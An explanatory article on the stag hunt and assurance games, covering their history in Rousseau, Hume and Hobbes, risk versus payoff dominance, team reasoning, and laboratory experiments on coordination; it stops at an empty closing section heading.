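# The stag hunt and the assurance game: how groups that would gain from cooperating fail to do so

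## The game, and how it differs from the prisoner's dilemma

The stag hunt is a game in the sense of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which several people each choose an action and each person's result depends on everyone's choices. In a stag hunt, everyone does best if all cooperate, but each player also has a safe option that gives a worse result than joint cooperation and a better one than a failed attempt at it. Economists often call the same structure an assurance game, mostly when it has many players. Philosophers and social scientists have used it to think about conventions, public works, treaties and the founding of states.

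The stag hunt deserves separate study because a group can fail to cooperate even when no one would gain by betraying the others. Each member can be right to stay with the safe option, given that the others are doing so, even though all would be better off if they switched together.

### Rousseau's deer and Hume's boat

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in the *Discourse on Inequality*, where Rousseau imagines how early humans first came to help one another. A group of men is hunting a deer, and each understands that he must keep to his post. But if a hare runs within reach of one of them, he goes after it, and having caught it he "worried very little about making his companions lose theirs". Rousseau's explanation was that these people gave no thought to tomorrow, so a hare in front of them outweighed a share of venison later. In the modern game, the hunter knows that the venison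 is better, but he leaves his post because he is not sure that the others will stay at theirs.

Skyrms (2001) points out in *The Stag Hunt* that the story doesn't specify how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays, or whether two men might chase the same hare. To define the game, Skyrms supposes that each hunter simply chooses between stag and hare. Nobody can catch a stag alone, but anyone can catch a hare whatever the others do. With two hunters, each gets a payoff of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Payoffs measure how much a player wants each outcome.

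| Your choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag, you get 4 by joining and 3 by hunting hare, so joining is the better choice. If the other hunter goes for a hare, you get 0 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so hare is the better choice. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore Nash equilibria, sets of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Everyone is worse off when both hunt hare, and a group that ends up in that equilibrium suffers a coordination failure.

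Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. R (reward) is what you get when both players cooperate, T (temptation) when you play safe against a cooperator, P (punishment) when both play safe, and S (sucker) when you cooperate alone. A two-player game is a stag hunt if R is greater than both T and P, and P is greater than S. Joint cooperation is stable because R exceeds T, so neither player gains by switching alone. Playing safe together is also stable because P exceeds S, but both players do better by cooperating because R exceeds P. These conditions leave open whether T is larger than P. In the hunt above both are 3, but Skyrms also counts as stag hunts games in which a hare hunter does a little better when the other player hunts stag, because there is less competition for hares.

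Some fifteen years before Rousseau wrote, David Hume's *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, described two men pulling the oars of a boat. They row together by convention, though neither has promised the other anything. If one stops, the other's rowing only tires him and gets them nowhere, so the payoffs have the same order as the hunters'. Hume wanted to explain why such arrangements hold. Each man does his part because he expects the other to do the same, and experience strengthens that expectation. Hume thought that respect for property had developed slowly in the same way, as people came to count on one another's restraint.

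If p is the probability that the other hunter will hunt stag, going for the stag yields 4p on average and the hare yields 3 for certain, so the stag is the better choice only if p is above three quarters. This threshold is the critical belief. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each hunter picks stag at random with probability three quarters and neither can gain by changing, but it matters mainly as the border between the other two. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects only 2 from the stag and so takes the hare. This is why game theorists call hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium here.

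### The prisoner's dilemma

People easily mistake the stag hunt for the much more famous prisoner's dilemma, in which all would also gain if all cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two prisoners separately. Each can stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect), and each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. In the version Skyrms uses, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. A player therefore always gets 1 more by defecting, so beliefs about the other player make no difference to the choice, and the only equilibrium is the one in which both defect.

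The two games differ only in the order of R and T, but that difference determines what sort of remedy can work. Suppose one stag hunter convinces the other that she will be at her post. He now wants to be at his, and if she knows she has convinced him, she wants to be at hers too. Their agreement needs no enforcement, because each prefers to keep it once each expects the other to. Now suppose one prisoner convinces the other that she will stay silent. He now expects a payoff of 4 from confessing, so he still prefers to confess. Such assurances don't help the prisoners cooperate, so someone has to change the payoff from defecting.

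The right remedy for overgrazing on a shared pasture depends on which game the herders are in. If each herder profits from adding a cow no matter what the neighbours do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where appeals to trust will fail and the village needs fences or fines. If each would gladly hold back provided the others did, they are in a stag hunt. A rule that all can see the others keeping may then be enough, and heavy policing would waste money. Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt is worse than the reverse, because herders who believe assurances that others will hold back lose out to neighbours who add cows anyway.

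The two games differ sharply when the players move in turn. In a stag hunt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* observes, taking turns removes the difficulty. If the first hunter has already done his part, the second does best to do hers, and the first, foreseeing this, starts on the stag. Taking turns does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, which the encyclopedia illustrates with another example from Hume. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit if each helped the other, but once the first farmer's corn is in, he has no reason to help the next day. His neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and both lose their harvests, Hume writes, "for want of mutual confidence and security". The neighbour's distrust is correct, however, and talking would give him no grounds to drop it so long as the two men deal only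 once.

Remedies for a prisoner's dilemma often go only far enough to turn it into a stag hunt. With Skyrms's payoffs, defecting yields 4 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, while cooperating yields 3 and 1. A fine of 1.5 on every defector reduces the payoffs from defecting to 2.5 and 0.5, so everyone cooperates without needing to trust anybody. But if the fine falls only on people who defect against a cooperator, perhaps because nobody else has a complaint to bring, defecting against a defector still yields 2. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. The players no longer gain by defecting against a cooperator, but each needs to be confident that the other will cooperate.

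### Isolation, assurance and thresholds

The economist Amartya Sen (1967) made the same distinction for groups of any size in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a paper on how much a society should save for the future. Hammond (2008) restates Sen's two games in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In the isolation paradox, each of many players does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. With two players, this is the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance problem, defecting is still better unless all the others cooperate, in which case a player does best to cooperate too.

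A population in an isolation paradox and one with an assurance problem would look alike from outside, because people in both save too little and wish that everyone saved more. In an isolation paradox, each person would rather spend even if guaranteed that all the others will save, so only compulsion or a subsidy will change the result. People with an assurance problem would save if they had that guarantee.

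In Sen's assurance problem, a single defector spoils cooperation for everyone, but many real projects can bear some absences. In a threshold game, which has many players, cooperation is worthwhile only if at least a set number cooperate. Sen's case is the one where that number is everybody. Suppose ten hunters face Skyrms's payoffs, the stag escapes unless all ten are at their posts, and each hunter thinks the others will turn up independently and with equal probability. To be three-quarters sure of a full party, a hunter must think each of the other nine about 97 percent likely to come. With a thousand hunters, all of them needed, the figure is 99.97 percent. With ten hunters, any seven of whom can bring down the stag, it is about 71 percent. The number of players therefore matters less than how many of them the project can do without.

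In *Of the origin of government*, Hume observed that cooperation is harder in large groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can easily know the other's mind and each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not do it. Skyrms takes this to mean that a stag hunt among many is harder than one between two because the problem of trust multiplies, but that is only half of what Hume says. Hume mentions the difficulty of coordinating so many people in a complicated plan, but adds that each of them "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expence" and would leave the burden to the others. This second problem is free riding, which can arise only if the meadow might get drained without you.

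A threshold can bring back the temptation to shirk. Suppose that draining the meadow takes seven hundred people and that every owner enjoys the dry land whether or not he dug. Once seven hundred are digging, another man adds nothing by joining them, and each of those digging would rather stay home if someone else took his place. This temptation doesn't arise in a hunting party that feeds only those who came, because when enough hunters are out, joining them yields 4 and hunting hares yields 3. A many-player project with a threshold is therefore an assurance game only if a person who could count on the others would still want to take part. Hume's own remedy was government, which he thought solved the problems of both planning and shirking.

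A related difficulty arises in very large groups. Hammond points out that one person among millions hardly changes the proportion who cooperate, so defecting may well remain each person's best choice however many others cooperate, unless the payoff from cooperating jumps when everyone does. Hammond's model of the assurance problem includes such a jump. In real projects, a threshold can create one. For example, a dyke that is almost finished protects no one.

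### How repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes argues with a character he calls the Foole, who holds that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so is to one's advantage. Hobbes answers that the Foole has ignored the future, because other people will not knowingly accept a covenant-breaker into their society. Skyrms works through this reply with numbers.

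Skyrms has two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another, so they can expect to play 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 rounds. They can use only two strategies, Trigger and Always Defect, which is the strategy of Hobbes's Foole. A player who uses Trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects in every later round, as Hobbes says people will.

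Over an expected 2.5 rounds, two Trigger players get 3 each per round, for an average total of 7.5 each. Two players who always defect get 2 each per round, for an average total of 5 each. When Trigger meets Always Defect, the defector gets 4 in the first round and the Trigger player gets 1. Both then defect and get 2 per round for an expected 1.5 more rounds, which adds 3 to each player's total. On average, the defector ends with 7 and the Trigger player with 4.

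| Payoff to you | One round | Repeated, with a 0.6 chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| R: both cooperate (or both use Trigger) | 3 | 7.5 |
| T: you defect, the other cooperates | 4 | 7 |
| P: both defect | 2 | 5 |
| S: you cooperate, the other defects | 1 | 4 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) is higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R). Over the repeated game, R is higher than T, while the payoff for mutual defection (P) is still higher than the payoff for cooperating against a defector (S). These are the payoffs of a stag hunt.

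The change depends on the chance, d, of another round. Against a Trigger player, Trigger earns 3/(1 − d), and Always Defect earns 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that Trigger does at least as well when 3 ≥ 4 − 2d, or d ≥ 0.5. A defector gains 1 in the first round, by getting 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later round, by getting 2 instead of 3. Defection therefore has no net gain if the players can expect at least one later round, and they expect exactly one when d = 0.5. Below that, as Skyrms notes, the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

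Above one half, cooperation and defection are both equilibria, so Hobbes's answer works only on a Foole who expects the people he meets, unlike himself, to cooperate. At 0.6, choosing Trigger over Always Defect gains you 0.5 if your partner also plays Trigger (7.5 against 7) and loses you 1 if your partner always defects (4 against 5). If your partner plays Trigger with probability p, Trigger is at least as good a choice as Always Defect when 0.5p is at least 1 − p, which means p must be at least two thirds. A player who looks only at the worst case will defect, because defecting guarantees at least 5 and Trigger guarantees only 4. Skyrms remarks that this puts the political philosopher John Rawls, who recommended the worst-case rule for choosing a social contract, on the side of the Foole.

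The longer the game is likely to last, the less confident a player needs to be that the other will cooperate. For these payoffs the required probability is (1 − d)/d, which falls from 1 at d = 0.5 to 1/2 at d = 2/3 and 1/4 at d = 0.8. It never reaches zero while the game can end, so players need some trust however patient they are. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma into the problem of cooperation in the stag hunt, without solving it.

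The result also requires that the game have no known last round. If both players know which round is the last, cooperating in it cannot bring them any later benefit, so they will defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, real people play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds. This suggests that they are less certain of one another's rationality than the argument assumes.

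### Payoffs stand for preferences

This analysis takes the payoffs as given, but in a real case someone has to work them out. They stand for everything a player cares about in an outcome, including money, guilt, loyalty, spite and the opinion of the neighbours. The players' ranking of the four outcomes alone determines which game they are in, but how confident they must be of each other before hunting stag also depends on how strongly they prefer some outcomes to others. If a share of the stag were worth 400 instead of 4, the two equilibria would be the same, but a hunter would go after it even if the chance of the other joining in were less than one in a hundred.

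An experimenter who pays people according to the table of a prisoner's dilemma controls their payments but not how they value the outcomes, so they may be playing a different game. Suppose each player receives 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for cooperating with a defector. If both players would feel as bad about cheating a cooperator as about losing 2, then defecting against a cooperator is worth only 2 to them, while mutual cooperation is still worth 3. They are in an assurance game, in which each would like to cooperate if the other does, but neither wants to cooperate alone.

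The preference has to be conditional in this way. Suppose a player gains an extra 2 from cooperating, whatever the partner does. Cooperating then yields 5 rather than 4 if the partner cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the partner defects, so the player cooperates without needing any assurance. Hammond proposes a "warm glow" of roughly this sort, in which players give their own cooperation extra weight, to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem. But in Hammond's formula the glow is strongest when few others cooperate and disappears when everyone does. It can stop defection from being the best choice in every case, but it does not by itself make universal cooperation stable. A taste for reciprocity does, because it takes effect precisely when the others have cooperated.

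Both players must have the taste for reciprocating, however. If a reciprocator is paired with someone who cares only about the money, the other player will defect whatever the reciprocator does. If the reciprocator knows this, she will defect too, since a payoff of 2 is better than 1. An observer could not tell from her choice alone whether she was unwilling to cooperate at all or only unwilling to cooperate by herself.

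## Why the safe choice can win: risk dominance

A hunter in the stag hunt can know every payoff, and know that the other hunter also prefers to share a stag, but still not know what the other will do. Game theorists call this strategic uncertainty.

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) describes a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but accepting pays on average only if the other person is more than 90 percent likely to accept, and that person has the same worry about you. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even if they could talk first.

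### How confident a hunter must be

In the hunt where a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, a hunter has to be three-quarters sure of the other. The same reasoning works for any payoffs. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields pR + (1 − p)S on average and playing safe yields pT + (1 − p)P. The two are equal when p(R − T) = (1 − p)(P − S), which gives the critical belief:

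p* = (P − S) / (R − T + P − S)

For the hunt above, the critical belief is 3/(1 + 3), or three quarters. P − S is what you lose by cooperating with someone who plays safe, and R − T is what you lose by playing safe against someone who cooperates. The critical belief is high when the first loss is much larger than the second. The basin of attraction of stag is one minus the critical belief, or one quarter here. It is the largest chance of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still worth choosing.

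The formula has no separate term for R − P, each hunter's gain from joint cooperation over joint caution. In a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann, R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0, so the critical belief is 7/8. If each hunter receives an extra 100 whenever the other hunts stag, R rises to 109 and T to 108. Joint cooperation is then worth far more, but the critical belief is still 7/8 because a hunter's own choice doesn't affect whether they receive the extra 100.

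### Comparing the two mistakes

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* sets out two ways of choosing between equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, so in a stag hunt the payoff-dominant equilibrium is always the one in which everyone hunts stag. Risk dominance in a two-player game depends on what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. Multiplying the two players' losses gives a product for each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the 4, 3, 0 hunt, each hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium. The products are 1 and 9, so hare is risk-dominant.

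When the players have the same payoffs, hare is risk-dominant exactly when P − S is greater than R − T. This is equivalent to the critical belief being above one half. It also means that T + P is greater than R + S, so hare is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare.

The product matters when the players differ. Suppose the first hunter has the payoffs above, but the second values venison so much that he would lose 6 by leaving a joint stag hunt and only 1 by hunting stag alone. The products are now 6 for stag and 3 for hare, so stag is risk-dominant. The first hunter still has to be three-quarters sure that the second will hunt stag. But the second needs only a one-in-seven chance that the first will join him, so the first has good reason to expect him to come.

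Harsanyi and Selten also explained where the players' doubts might come from. As van Damme and Carlsson describe it, each hunter assigns some probability to the other hunting stag and chooses the best reply. An observer who doesn't know this probability treats every value from zero to one as equally likely. In the 4, 3, 0 hunt, a hunter chooses stag only if the probability is above three quarters, so the observer expects each hunter to choose stag with a probability of one quarter. If the hunters share this forecast, both prefer hare. Van Damme and Carlsson call the selection rule somewhat ad hoc because it assumes that all values are equally likely.

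Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, give two examples that differ in a single number. In the first, cooperating alone leaves you with −1:

| Your choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 | −1 |
| Hare | −1 | 0 |

In the second, it leaves you with −100:

| Your choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
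|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 | −100 |
| Hare | −1 | 0 |

Both games have the same two equilibria, and in both everyone prefers the stag equilibrium. The critical belief is one third in the first game and about 98 percent in the second, so a hunter who is 95 percent sure that the other will hunt stag should hunt stag in the first game and hare in the second. Payoff dominance selects the stag equilibrium in both games, while risk dominance selects stag in the first and hare in the second.

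### Caution and attitudes to risk

Risk dominance is easy to confuse with maximin, the worst-case rule that Rawls recommended. If a shared stag is worth 400, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, a maximin player hunts hare, because the worst outcome is 3 from hunting hare and 0 from hunting stag. Risk dominance favours stag in that game, because a hunter who wrongly chooses hare loses 397 and one who wrongly chooses stag loses 3.

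Hare's advantage also does not depend on a dislike of gambling with money. The payoffs already include any such dislike, so hare is risk-dominant in the 4, 3, 0 hunt even for hunters who are happy to gamble.

Risk aversion can make stag less attractive when players are paid in money. Suppose the payments are $4, $3 and $0, and a player's satisfaction is the square root of the money. The payoffs become 2, about 1.73 and 0, and the critical belief rises from 0.75 to about 0.87. Experimenters can remove this effect by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, since a player who maximises expected utility then wants as many chances as possible, whatever her attitude to risk. Dal Bó and colleagues found that paying people this way did not change how often they chose stag.

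### More than two hunters

With two players, several theories of equilibrium selection agree with risk dominance. With more, they come apart, because a hunter also has to consider whether the others will act alike. Suppose that ten hunters must all turn up to catch the stag, and set the value of a shared stag at 1 and of a failed hunt at 0. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four theories, which for this hunt amount to different assumptions about the other nine:

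| What a hunter assumes about the other nine | Hare is selected if it is worth more than |
|---|---|
| They act as one, and are equally likely to hunt stag or hare | 0.5 |
| Each separately hunts stag with the probability in Harsanyi and Selten's forecast | about 0.18 |
| The number who hunt stag is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine | 0.1 |
| Each separately is equally likely to hunt stag or hare | about 0.002 |

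If a hare is worth three quarters of a share of the stag, as in the two-player hunt, all four theories select hare. If it is worth 0.15 of a share, the first two select stag and the last two select hare. Van Damme and Carlsson's own theory has the threshold of 0.1, which they derive from small private errors in the hunters' estimates of what a hare is worth. They find it counterintuitive that the theory with the threshold of 0.5 gives the same threshold for any number of hunters.

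### The case for the better equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. They argued that risk matters only when players are uncertain what the others will do. If one equilibrium is better for everybody, it is obvious what everyone should do, so the uncertainty disappears. A related argument draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the hunters could talk, they would persuade each other to hunt stag. Since both know this, they can reach the same conclusion without talking.

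Van Damme and Carlsson object that such arguments "almost amount to simply postulating collective rationality". Each hunter chooses alone, and what is best for the pair is not yet a reason for either of them to act. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, make a similar objection to virtual bargaining, a recent theory that people do what they would have agreed to do had they bargained. They argue that if no bargain was actually made, neither player has rational grounds to expect the other to keep it.

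In the stag hunt, common knowledge of rationality does not rule out either choice. Common knowledge means that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A rational player has reason to expect her partner to hunt stag only if he has reason to expect the same of her, and his reason depends in turn on what she has reason to expect of him. Gold and Colman conclude that the standard assumptions cannot select the better equilibrium.

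The difficulty remains even when there is no safe option. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses High, but each player has a reason to choose it only if the other does. A player with no information cannot justify High by assuming that the other is equally likely to choose either. On that assumption, High yields 1 on average and Low yields a half, so the other player would reason the same way and choose High for certain, and the two choices would not be equally likely.

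The same objection applies to risk dominance as a theory of perfectly rational players. If hunters who expect an even chance of stag or hare both choose hare, and both can work this out, neither should expect an even chance. Common knowledge of rationality therefore selects neither stag nor hare. The assumption of an even chance makes more sense as a description of limited reasoning. In cognitive hierarchy theory, which Gold and Colman discuss as a rival explanation, some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others reply to those. In the 4, 3, 0 hunt, hare is the best reply both to random play and to hare.

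Harsanyi later changed his mind because of an argument Aumann published in 1990. In Aumann's game, a hunter who hunts hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if not. Each hunter therefore wants the other to hunt stag, whatever he plans to do himself, and would promise to hunt stag either way to encourage it. The promise is therefore no evidence of what he will do, and if a spoken agreement gives no assurance, an unspoken one can hardly give any. The argument is weaker for the 4, 3, 0 hunt, where a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by misleading him.

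According to Gold and Colman, Aumann's argument convinced Harsanyi to stop giving priority to payoff dominance, which he and Selten had already considered a temporary and unsatisfactory solution. Harsanyi's replacement, *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these incentives to estimate how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable one.

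### Team reasoning

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach and the philosopher Natalie Gold defended the better equilibrium in a different way. In standard game theory, a player asks what she should do to get what she wants, given what she expects the others to do. In team reasoning, she asks "what should we do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the group, and does her part in it. For two hunters, the best combination is for both to hunt stag. If it is common knowledge that both reason in this way, both will hunt stag.

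Team reasoning is different from caring about the other player. Suppose each hunter in the 4, 3, 0 hunt gives the other's payoff the same weight as his own, so both value every outcome at the average of their two payoffs. Hunting stag together is then worth 4, hunting hare together 3, and a mismatch 1.5. The critical belief falls from three quarters to three eighths, so stag becomes risk-dominant, but both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, and each hunter still has to guess what the other will do. According to *Cooperation fairness and team reasoning*, most theorists of team reasoning hold that no credible change to the payoffs could produce the recommendations of team reasoning.

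The other hunter may not be a team reasoner, so Bacharach's theory includes a probability, ω (omega), that any given player thinks in terms of "we". In the version that Gold and Sugden (2007) present, only the team reasoners need to know ω. They choose whatever gives the team the highest average payoff, allowing for the chance that some players are not team reasoners.

In the 4, 3, 0 hunt, suppose the team's payoff is the sum of the two hunters' payoffs, and anyone who reasons as an individual hunts hare. Let ω be the probability that a hunter is a team reasoner. If team reasoners hunt stag, the total is 8 when both hunters are team reasoners, 3 when only one is, and 6 when neither is. The average is 8ω² + 6ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)². If team reasoners hunt hare, the total is always 6. Stag is therefore better for the team only if ω is above three quarters, the same threshold as for an individual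 hunter's confidence that the other will hunt stag. The thresholds match because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, so any change in the team's total comes from the payoffs of those who hunt stag.

Sugden's theory requires trust more explicitly. His team reasoners never knowingly make a sacrifice for the team, so they do their part only if they have reason to believe the others will do theirs. A public announcement or an existing convention might give them that reason. In later work, Sugden also allows players to settle on a convention that is not the best available, as long as it leaves everyone better off than they could guarantee for themselves. Team reasoning in this version no longer singles out the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

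Team reasoning therefore assumes much of the trust that a stag hunt requires, but it does reduce the number of equilibria from two to one when both hunters are commonly known to be team reasoners and not just rational individuals. It remains to explain why a hunter should think of himself as part of a team, or believe that the other does. Bacharach regarded this as a matter of psychology and thought that nobody reasons their way into it. Sugden treats it as a choice that rationality does not require.

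The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that an individual can recognise that a group she belongs to could bring about results she prefers to any she could achieve alone. Gold and Colman reply that this judges the group by the individual's goals. Once groups can also count as agents, they argue, Hurley's view needs an argument for why the individual's goals should take priority. They think the best grounds for identifying with a group are probably moral.

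### Allowing for differences between people

A theorist can predict what a group of hunters will do without settling what each of them ought to do. A selection criterion can account for differences in how people think about the game. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva 2024) starts from two games that both have a critical belief of about 0.54. Between the first round and round 75, the share of players choosing stag fell from 64 to 50 percent in one game and rose from 81 to 88 percent in the other. Silva attributes the difference to the second game's larger gap between what players got from hunting stag together and what they got from hunting hare together.

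Silva proposes a measure called relative salience, which combines the size of the prize with the risk. He assumes that each person's choice depends partly on tastes an experimenter cannot see, such as what the player plans to do with the winnings. The payoffs are rescaled so that a shared stag is worth 1 and hunting stag alone is worth 0. The payoff when both hunt hare is then h, and the payoff for hunting hare while the other hunts stag is t. The appeal of the stag's prize is e/(e + e^h), the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer stag when comparing only the two joint outcomes. The appeal of the hare's safety is e^h/(e^h + e^(1 − t)), the chance that such a person would prefer hare when comparing only the loss from hunting stag while the other hunts hare, h, with the loss from hunting hare while the other hunts stag, 1 − t. The exponentials follow from a standard assumption about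 how the hidden tastes vary. Relative salience is the first chance divided by the second, and people are predicted to be more likely to choose stag when it is above 1.

In Aumann's game the two numbers are about 0.56 and 0.66, so relative salience is 0.84 and hare is more likely. In the version that pays each hunter an extra 100 whenever the other hunts stag, the numbers are about 0.72 and 0.51, so relative salience is 1.40 and stag is more likely. The critical belief is 7/8 in both games. Across ten experiments with 2,528 individual choices, Silva found that relative salience predicted behaviour better than the critical belief and two other measures built from the payoffs.

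A hunter who cares only about her own payoff still has no direct reason to respond to the extra 100, because she cannot affect it. She has an indirect reason if she thinks the larger prize will lead other people to hunt stag. Once she is more than 7/8 sure that her partner will hunt stag, her best reply is to do the same.

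## What people do in experiments, in pairs and in groups

Theory does not rule out either equilibrium of the stag hunt, so economists have run experiments to see which one people reach. Participants usually sit at separate computers, choose between actions with neutral names such as "1" and "2", and earn money according to the payoff table.

### Pairs who cannot talk

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) reports what Dal Bó and colleagues regard as the first experiment on the stag hunt. Two players who both chose stag got 1,000 points each. A player who chose hare got 800 whatever the other did, and a player who chose stag alone got nothing. Stag was the better choice only for a player more than 80 percent sure that the other would choose it too. Each participant played every other participant only twice, which left little chance to build trust with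 a particular partner. The points counted as chances of winning a prize, which removes the effect of risk aversion. Messages would have helped the players a good deal, and without them they overwhelmingly chose hare.

Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, ran three sessions of the game without messages. Each session had ten people, who played forty rounds with random partners. A shared stag was worth 40 cents and a hare 32. Participants chose stag 42 percent of the time overall and 30 percent of the time in the last ten rounds, but no session resembled the average, because two converged on hare and the third on stag. People in the same session adjust to one another's choices, so thirty people in three sessions are closer to three independent observations than to thirty.

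Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight earlier experiments, including the one by Cooper and colleagues. The data cover 970 participants and 18 sets of payoffs. In all eight experiments, players changed partners between rounds and could not communicate. The shortest experiment had eight rounds, so the reanalysis compares choices in the first and eighth rounds. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 of the 18 games and stag in only two, so the early experiments mostly studied games that favor caution.

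Participants chose stag more often when its basin of attraction was larger, and this relationship was stronger in the eighth round than in the first. Risk dominance predicted choices less reliably. In both games where stag was risk-dominant, most people were choosing it by the eighth round. But in games where hare was risk-dominant, everyone was choosing stag by then in some sessions and no one was in others.

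This variation helps explain why experimenters had drawn opposite conclusions. Cooper and colleagues wrote that "coordination failures always occur", while Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2003 that players chose the payoff-dominant action more often than not. Differences in payoffs explain some of the disagreement, but results varied widely even among games with a basin of 0.2, the value in Cooper and colleagues' game. Stag was more common in the experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

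### Sixteen games with one partner

Most of the older games had basins between one fifth and one third, and the experiments differed in many details besides the payoffs. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 70 Brown University undergraduates. In each of 15 rounds, the students played 16 stag hunts at once with the same partner, then changed partners. Players always got 90 points each if both hunted stag and 60 each if both hunted hare. The games differed only in S, the payoff for hunting stag alone, and T, the payoff for hunting hare while the other player hunts stag. At the end, the experimenters drew one game from one round at random and paid $35 per 100 points for it.

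The table gives the percentage of participants who chose stag in the last round, with the basin of attraction of stag in brackets.

| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 85 | 50% (0.20) | 21% (0.14) | 11% (0.11) | 9% (0.09) |
| T = 65 | 84% (0.56) | 36% (0.45) | 20% (0.38) | 10% (0.33) |
| T = 45 | 96% (0.69) | 80% (0.60) | 40% (0.53) | 19% (0.47) |
| T = 25 | 97% (0.76) | 96% (0.68) | 91% (0.62) | 57% (0.57) |

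In the first round, 40 percent of participants chose stag in the game with the smallest basin, and 84 percent did in the game with the largest. The gap widened with experience, and by the end 9 percent chose stag in the first game and 97 percent in the second. The size of the basin mattered most above one half. Below that, a somewhat larger basin made little difference to how many people chose stag.

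Dal Bó and Fréchette had found the same pattern in 2018, when they pooled experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas from fifteen articles. As in Skyrms's answer to the Foole, a player in such a game can be thought of as choosing between Trigger and Always Defect. People seldom cooperated when Trigger was not risk-dominant, and the size of its basin made little difference. Once Trigger was risk-dominant, people cooperated more as its basin grew. With the payoffs in Skyrms's example, Trigger is risk-dominant only when the chance of another round is above two thirds. Cooperation is an equilibrium at Skyrms's figure of 0.6, but these experiments suggest that few people would cooperate.

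The new experiment also showed that people may fail to hunt stag even when stag is risk-dominant. In the game with T at 45 and S at 20, stag has a basin of 0.53, yet only 40 percent chose it in the last round, a smaller share than in the game with T at 85 and S at 40, where the basin is only 0.20. With T at 25 and S at 10, where stag is again risk-dominant, the share choosing stag rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another.

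Two of the games have nearly the same basin but ended differently. With T at 65 and S at 40, the basin is 0.56, and 84 percent chose stag in the last round. With T at 25 and S at 10, the basin is 0.57, and 57 percent chose stag. The basins are similar because they depend only on the ratio between the loss from wrongly choosing hare and the loss from wrongly choosing stag. Those losses are 25 and 20 points in the first game, and 65 and 50 in the second. Participants may have given extra weight to the size of the loss from hunting stag alone. But there were only four sessions, and the one that fell below 20 percent pulled down the average for the second game.

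To test whether risk aversion was behind the caution, Dal Bó and colleagues had another 70 people play the same 16 games for chances of winning $35, so that 60 points brought a 60 percent chance of the prize instead of $21. Choices differed significantly between the two forms of payment in three of the 16 games in the first round, and in none by the last. Some of the older experiments had paid in money and others in chances of a prize, with no consistent difference in how often people chose stag. Doubt about the partner therefore explains the caution better than risk aversion does, at least when $35 is at stake.

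### Playing one game at a time

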